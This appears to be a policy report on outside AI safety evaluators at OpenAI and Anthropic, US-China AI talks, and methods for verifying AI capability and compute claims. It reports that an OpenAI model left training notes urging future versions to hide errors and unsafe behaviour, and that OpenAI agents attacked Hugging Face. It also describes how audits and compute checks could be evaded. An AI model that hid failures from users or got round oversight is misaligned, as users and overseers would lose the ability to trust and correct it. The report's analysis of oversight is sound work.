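Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. METR uses its own money. Reporters covering the November agreements did not say whether OpenAI was paying Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire.

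### How Apollo will test OpenAI's claims

Apollo will test four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. In plainer words, they are:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Models do not attempt subversion even in demanding tests.
3. Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

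To check the first claim, Apollo can examine training data, rewards, records of the models' reasoning and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI has reason to want this examination. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

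The third claim is the hardest to establish because it is a claim that something never happened. If Apollo checked 10,000 randomly chosen work sessions and found no attempts, it could be 95 per cent confident that attempts occurred in fewer than about 0.03 per cent of sessions. If OpenAI had run a million sessions, there could still have been about 300 attempts, or 600 if reviewers would recognize only half of the attempts they saw. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth, since finding no attempts means little if the reviewers couldn't have spotted one.

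Apollo Research argues that an outsider can examine a company's secret training records and publish only a conclusion, which makes the company's claim more credible without revealing the secrets. Apollo also thinks that specialists could apply their expertise at several companies, but only if such reviews become normal rather than something one cooperative developer allows.

Under Apollo's publication rules, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

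The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher, for example, that one training exercise rewarded models for hiding failures, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either confirm the fact independently, such as from the training records, or get a formal statement from OpenAI, called an "attestation" in the agreement. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

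This protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken. It also gives the company considerable influence over evidence that exists only in people's memories. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation can't tell whether the employee was wrong or the company was embarrassed.

### Narrow questions and approved interviewees

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*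 (2026), an NPR report.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to interview other employees, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of common standards is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access. The interview rules also weaken the audit where it could be most useful, because an employee who knows of an unreported problem is less likely to describe it if the company will hear about the conversation.

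Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic listed such checks among the main purposes of embedded evaluators when it announced the partnership. An assessor confined to one training run can learn a lot about that run, but not whether managers ignored a warning about another one.

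Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. The three had inside knowledge of the negotiations, but they may have judged OpenAI harshly because they had just lost their jobs. OpenAI reportedly fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

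### Doubts about the evaluators

Other critics distrust the evaluators. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR has accepted free access to and use of AI models from companies it has worked with.

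METR doesn't take fees from the companies it evaluates, and in August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months from other sources. It still isn't fully independent, because it can't do this work without access and the companies decide who gets it. An evaluator that expects to return next year has some reason to avoid a quarrel over redactions. METR has published uncomfortable findings, which suggests that this pressure hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't see what it might have left out.

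In September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies and that no payment should depend on their findings. Accenture may not meet the first condition, because it also helps other businesses adopt AI, perhaps including Anthropic's products. Goodfire's independence is also uncertain. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which could suggest either closeness to OpenAI or a wish to stay independent of it.

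An evaluator can also be a security risk to the laboratory it audits. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But METR becomes a more attractive target for spies as it gains access to more laboratories.

### What the law adds

All seven arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives officials more power by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request technical access to the model, including its source code, to investigate serious risks or to judge whether a company is obeying the law when the company's documents are not enough. But the Act's definition of such models excludes those used only for research and development before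 they go on the market, so the Commission may have trouble inspecting the unreleased models that outside evaluators now most want to see.

California requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the rule doesn't require them to hire any. The state could learn more from the lawsuit its attorney general filed against OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can seek internal documents and sworn testimony, which no evaluator has the power to demand.

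### What an outsider learns about capabilities

Most of these audits examine safety practice. They may show that a monitor misses certain behaviour or that a training method encourages deception, but they reveal little about how capable a model is or how fast its successors are improving. The most important exception by early December was METR's 5 November review of Anthropic's capability research.

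METR's review of Anthropic predates the embedded team. Anthropic's rules set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on training, compute and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

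METR's main measure was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing its other evidence, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but said the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR still had this much uncertainty after 11 weeks inside the company.

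METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this estimate very uncertain. If the current pace is twice the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees reported being up to 12 times as productive, because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

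METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A rival that counted only Anthropic's chips could therefore have missed a doubling in the speed of Anthropic's research.

The review also revealed models that outsiders could not have tested. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models matter more than this small difference suggests. He argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump in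 ability followed by progress at the old rate.

METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what was driving its acceleration would hand other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

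McCandlish's reason is plausible, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to welcome the conclusion and hide the details. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's research is accelerating. The finding also supported Amodei's case for slowing the industry down. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evaluators were probably not just confirming their own beliefs.

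Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's August statement could still have been true, because METR's estimate described October and Anthropic had trained new models in between. McCandlish promised a report from Anthropic on where it stood against its own rules.

METR's figure describes how fast the models are improving on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score. It doesn't measure how good the unreleased models are at hacking or designing weapons. A foreign government could learn from the review that Anthropic has stronger models than it sells and is probably improving them faster than before, but it wouldn't learn what those models can do.

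## How Washington and Beijing have received the idea, 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but by early December neither government had publicly agreed to let the other inspect its AI laboratories. They had agreed to keep talking about AI's risks and benefits, and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Bessent also hoped to compare how the two countries test new models.

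### Three summits

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China objected strongly to American controls on AI chips. The Foreign Ministry's North America department led China's delegation, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate technical rules, and China seemed to treat the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. More than two years passed without another round, which Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, found remarkable given the pace of AI development (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

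President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry said follow-up work would continue through the same trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping talks on AI risk separate from any on export controls. One advantage of combining AI with trade is that senior officials attend, since Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead on both. But a tariff dispute could now stop the AI talks too, and the trade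 truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government published an account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both describe, in almost the same words, a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another session in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on research.

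The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said Xi had agreed to use it, but this was not in the Chinese text. The difference would matter in a treaty because an inspector would need to know whether "super intelligence" covered today's models.

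The incident channel was just as loosely defined. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would trigger it or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

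On 10 November Bessent added the plan to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Such an exchange could help a Chinese official interpret an American test score, for instance by showing how much help the model had received. But a company can describe how it tests for hacking skill without revealing how well its newest model did.

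### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, China's account quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that, two months after the governments announced the incident channel, it was still unclear what the channel would cover or how it would work.

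Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. He told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

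The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI is plausible, because Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But only one side has described this wider agreement, and it would be very hard to verify. An inspector could see whether a command system had a button for human approval, but not whether an officer under fire would think before pressing it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

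It is unclear whether the two presidents discussed Bessent's plan to compare testing practices. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed another session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### American reasons for caution

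Trump is cautious mainly because he believes the United States is winning. He said in September that countries don't open up to each other when they are ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with inviting inspectors, though it is not a formal refusal. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

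He sounded slightly more open to rules after the Shenzhen summit. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he announced that the two leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails" and said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also ruled out any regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would probably include an international inspectorate.

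Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay at the frontier because their models were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese ones. He also said that any AI attack came from Chinese models. That claim is wrong as stated, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Hackers may still use Chinese models more often, but Bessent's argument needs evidence of how often they use each country's models, and he gave none.

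American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described "industrial-scale" Chinese efforts to steal American companies' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). One disputed method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model partly on another model's answers. This requires access only to the finished model. A Chinese inspector inside an American laboratory might also learn how its researchers trained the model, which would be much more valuable.

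Chip controls give Washington another reason to keep inspectors out. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November it announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best American chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. The controls are meant to limit Chinese developers' computing power. If Chinese inspectors took home a method for training the same model with half the computing power, that would undo part of the controls' effect. Anthropic had already withheld evidence from METR's published review for fear of helping other developers, and American officials would presumably be more worried about helping China.

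Former US officials argued in July that discussing AI safety with China would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but people in Beijing can read it too, and a Chinese official might dislike the talks for the same reason. Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal because he suspected Eisenhower wanted that kind of insight into the Soviet Union.

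### What Beijing suspects

On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of using its rules on chips and overseas computing to suppress Chinese AI. It also rejected US Treasury sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up and its investors, saying the Treasury had no factual basis for accusing them of stealing trade secrets (World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*).

China's suspicion extends to American safety proposals. In the September essay in which he proposed embedded evaluators, Dario Amodei also called for blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorized distillation and preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. He claimed that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. When Reuters asked about the essay on 14 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that "threat narratives" and vicious competition would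 only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to Amodei's framing and had not committed China for or against any particular way of slowing development.

American officials say openly that they want to hold China back, and they announced the November chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should open its laboratories while the United States uses chip controls to stay ahead. Gromyko made a similar complaint in 1947, when he said that the American plan for atomic inspection would protect an American monopoly.

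But that doesn't prove that American warnings about AI are insincere. Amodei also wants outsiders to examine his own company, and Anthropic has let METR do so. The suspicion is also convenient for any Chinese official with other reasons to avoid inspectors, such as protecting military research or hiding how far behind a laboratory is.

Both countries are also gathering partners. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and it soon had 37 members. In November the State Department released a declaration by ten members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares the two groups to the Warsaw Pact and NATO, but notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both and that Singapore works with both powers. Countries like these might one day supply inspectors whom both sides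 trust at least a little.

Chinese proposals for the dialogue have concentrated on risk. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, said after the first session that the two sides had run short of time and would take up specific issues in November. It suggested that they agree on what counts as a serious risk, let more countries take part, and set rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report. These rules would be stricter than anything the two governments had announced but would still rely on each government to report on itself. Gilad Abiri went a little further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

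### What Chinese regulators can inspect

Chinese officials already have powers over the country's companies that no American evaluator has. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, regulators can inspect a provider's training data, labelling methods and algorithms. Some companies must also pass a security assessment before launching a product. In his interview with The Indian Express, Zhao compared these powers with Amodei's proposal.

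| | Chinese regulators | Embedded evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who looks | Government officials | An independent outside organization |
| When | At certain points before launch, and afterwards | Continuously, while the company develops a model |
| What they examine | Training data, labelling, algorithms and risks before launch | The training process, and whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold |
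| What gives them access | Binding rules on companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | The company's consent |

Chinese regulators' powers are stronger in one respect, because a company can't turn a regulator away. But these powers depend on whether the company offers a service to the public. They might not cover a laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research, or a company that publishes a model's weights for others to download, since publishing weights may not legally count as providing a service.

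China also has voluntary guidance that comes closer to what METR and Apollo examine. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, lists risks including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training as well as before release, but it does not give outside evaluators the right to enter a laboratory.

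These powers could help China prepare for an international audit, because its officials have experience asking companies for training data. But the powers alone would do little to reassure Washington. An American official would have to trust a Chinese regulator's report on a Chinese company, and that regulator answers to the government the Americans are worried about.

### Who would do the testing

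Neither government is well equipped to test the most advanced models itself. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, compare their resources in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The main American testing agency, a Commerce Department centre called CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers just one.

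The comparison makes the American effort look slightly worse than it is, because the British institute also tests American models and shares some of that work with its American counterpart. Even so, $15 million is very little, given that METR raised commitments of nearly five times as much in six months of 2026. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, the leading companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord. But Lee and Hedlin say it is still unclear what part the government would play in checking the companies' tests.

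China has no central agency like CAISSI, so its cyberspace regulator, industry ministry, economic planning commission and science ministry share the work. Some of these bodies lack technical skill, and many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's top models or internal records. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of advanced models. Those visits show that it takes the issue seriously, but they were discussions with managers, not tests of the models.

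The Chinese developer Z.ai has worked with the AI safety organization Concordia on a framework for deciding which models to publish, which sorts them into three zones. A company can release the weights of a "green" model in full. It should restrict access to a "yellow" model while it studies the risks, and hold back a "red" one until a review is complete. If China let them in, foreign evaluators could check how a company applies such a framework, but the framework does not limit how dangerous a model can be while it stays inside the company.

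The shortage of testers affects even the modest plan for an incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. No U.S. federal law specifically requires this. A Chinese official could therefore hear nothing from Washington either because nothing had happened or because an American company had kept an accident to itself.

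### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such tools would let the United States and China slow down together without having to take each other's word for it.

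Amodo gives examples of what the tools might check. A developer could prove that a group of chips was only running finished models, not training new ones. It could also prove that the model helping its researchers was the one that had passed a safety test, or that it had trained a model with the agreed code and data. In each case the developer would keep its model weights and customers' data secret.

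Amodo is testing one approach on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Its equipment copies the data passing between the machines so a checker can repeat some of the computations and compare the results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a tougher trial on older H100 chips. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's checks, and publishes both failures and successes.

Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Its comparison with the Joint Verification Experiment is also generous. In 1988 two rival governments had agreed that they wanted to measure the size of an explosion, while Amodo says it still needs companies and governments to tell it which claims about AI matter most. The letter was also addressed only to Washington, and Beijing may be slow to trust instruments that Washington has paid for and tested on its own.

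### Reactions and predictions

There is little direct public evidence of how either government reacts to an evaluator's findings about the other side's models. A fairly close example came on 1 September, when China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what an AI system can reach. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack shortly before. The regulator may have been responding to that report or to earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its warning concerned a loss of control, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to news that an American model had become much more capable.

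On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The two presidents met in Shenzhen two weeks later. China's account of the meeting did not mention the technological rivalry, so it doesn't show whether METR's estimate had alarmed anyone in Beijing.

The evidence from Washington is no better. Bessent's comments on Chinese models were about cyberattacks, and Kratsios's memo was about theft. Neither shows how American officials would react to a Chinese company that published frank test results. They might welcome its honesty or treat a high hacking score as proof that Bessent was right.

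Chinese scholars have said more about what could go wrong without communication. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua warns that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack. This is a forecast, though the Hugging Face attack makes it easy to imagine. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would at first have had little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

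Experts in the United States expect modest results. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger for the incident channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. He told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

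Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, an audit that revealed a narrow gap could weaken Trump's interest in talking and strengthen China's hope of overtaking the United States. An audit that revealed a wide gap might reassure Trump but would also give him less reason to offer China anything in return for restraint.

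## How to design a capability audit that a rival state could believe

If Washington and Beijing let outsiders measure what their most advanced AI models can do, they would have to agree on which claim to test, what the host country declares, who inspects, what the inspectors see, how they test the models, what they report and what happens if they find something bad. Since 2024, researchers have proposed options for each of these steps. Their proposals mainly concern treaties that would limit AI, but an audit before an agreement could use many of the same methods.

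### Choosing a claim

A government can't prove that it has "no dangerous AI", because the phrase has no agreed meaning and the claim covers every computer in the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that narrower claims let inspectors skip parts of the work. Each claim in this table requires everything in the rows above it, and more.

| Claim | What inspectors must establish |
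| --- | --- |
| "This model scores below 40% on this hacking test" | They have the right model, and the score reflects its real ability |
| "We trained it with no more than a stated amount of computation" | The training records are true |
| "We have trained nothing stronger at our declared data centres" | The records account for all the chips there |
| "Nobody in the country has trained anything stronger" | There are no undeclared data centres |

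The rival cares most about the last claim, which is the hardest to test. The first is much easier to test, but it helps only if the rival thinks the hacking test measures something it fears. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar trade-off in deciding when a limit on AI should end. Conditions that everyone can check tend to be poorer measures of the danger.

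Inspectors can't avoid the problem by examining the model's inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says current methods for understanding them are inadequate for proving a model's properties to another party.

### Declaring sites and computing power

Baker and colleagues propose that developers and cloud companies declare the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The first declaration would reveal the chips' locations and approximate number. An enemy could use it to choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were. The second declaration would cover models, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, so developers would submit it through systems that check the contents without showing them to inspectors.

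The proposals differ widely on how small a project must be to escape declaration. Baker and colleagues would cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cover any group of more than 16 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to do the amount of training the proposal bans. A threshold that low leaves little room for cheating, but many universities and ordinary businesses would also have to declare their computers. A first audit of leading developers could use a much higher threshold.

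The UN board's brief discusses a second source of evidence. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would check for that notice before supplying the chips. This would expose a developer that left a run out of its declaration, unless the developer used its own data centre or rented one in a country outside the system.

### Why chips are easier to audit than ideas

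Inspectors can count chips. They can also compare a declaration with factory records, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting, which tries to explain how a data centre used all its chips. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips that run for 90 days, which makes 21.6 million chip-hours:

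1. The operator logs every job and the chip-hours it used.
2. Inspectors pick log entries at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, rerunning 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one.
3. Inspectors subtract the verified work from the total. If they can account for 95 per cent, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain, enough to keep 500 chips busy for the whole period.
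4. They judge whether 500 chips could have done anything that matters.

The second step is hard because the same AI job does not always produce exactly the same output twice, and a cheat could design code and data to pass the rerun. Baker and colleagues list how to detect such fakes among the problems that still need research.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a simpler check, in which the auditor sends puzzles to random chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

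Auditors have no total for algorithms equivalent to a chip count, so they cannot calculate how many a company has left undeclared. Better algorithms also make the chip count less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three.

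Scher and colleagues would check research mainly through people. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and the United States and China would place auditors in organizations whose work resembles banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which may be few enough to make this feasible. But the records would also give a foreign intelligence service a list of people worth recruiting.

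Whistleblowing would work poorly against small teams. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. A project known to 50 people has a 64 per cent chance of being reported, while one known to ten has only an 18 per cent chance.

Automated research is even harder to audit. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing model isn't doing AI research, since both research and ordinary customer service consist of running a finished model. They worried less about this in August 2025 because it wasn't clear then that models could contribute much. That assumption looks out of date now that METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI.

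### Choosing the inspectors

A rival state would trust its own inspectors most, but the host would consider them the most dangerous option. An international agency would be less threatening, but it could be slow to form, and the host could still refuse to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency depends on states' consent and can't enforce its rules by itself, and predicts that an AI equivalent would have the same limits. Evaluators hired by the company being audited would be the easiest to arrange, but a foreign government would have the least reason to believe them.

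Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview each other's researchers, and the researcher's government could observe. An observer might stop an interviewer from bullying or recruiting the researcher. But a researcher is unlikely to describe a secret project while an official from their own government is listening. OpenAI's interview rules raise the same problem.

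The UN board's brief describes monitoring equipment as attractive where the parties can't agree on a human inspector. They would still have to trust the equipment's manufacturer, and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is American.

### Giving access without giving away the model

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so the aim is to test it without letting them out. Chemical inspectors could rely on shrouds under managed access, but a cloth over a server hides nothing useful. The closest equivalent is confidential computing, which works like this:

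1. The inspectors and the developer write a test program, and each side examines the code.
2. The developer supplies the weights and the inspectors supply the test questions, both in encrypted form.
3. A secure part of the chip decrypts them, runs only the agreed program and releases only the result.
4. The chip adds a digital signature to show that the result came from that program.

The weights stay hidden from the inspectors and the questions from the developer. Harack and the UN board both doubt that current versions would withstand every government.

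If both sides built and guarded a neutral data centre, inspectors would not have to trust the host's computers. Harack and colleagues would combine such a centre with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. The records would give inspectors raw evidence for later checks, but only from data centres they already know about.

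Inspectors could start using some less advanced methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras, almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 guide to Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The table compares the main options.

| Method | Reveals | Conceals | When it could work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips in person | Number, type and location of chips | What the chips are doing | Almost immediately (MIRI) |
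| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret work, if someone talks | Anything the staff keep quiet | With little preparation, though nobody knows how well (Baker and colleagues) |
| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | That the chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Code, models and customer data | After minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Power meters and other sensors | Energy use and patterns of activity | The content of the work | After more research (Baker and colleagues) |
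| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test | Weights and test questions | Now, but not securely against every state (UN Scientific Advisory Board) |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared job | Most other details | One version in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |

Harack and colleagues thought rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years, but they expected only limited progress on AI weapons even after five years. The UN board's brief reports a much wider range of opinion on monitoring equipment that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic experts expected large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

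The proposals agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Aaron Scher contributed to three of them, and he, Baker and Harack all took part in the meeting that informed the UN board's brief.

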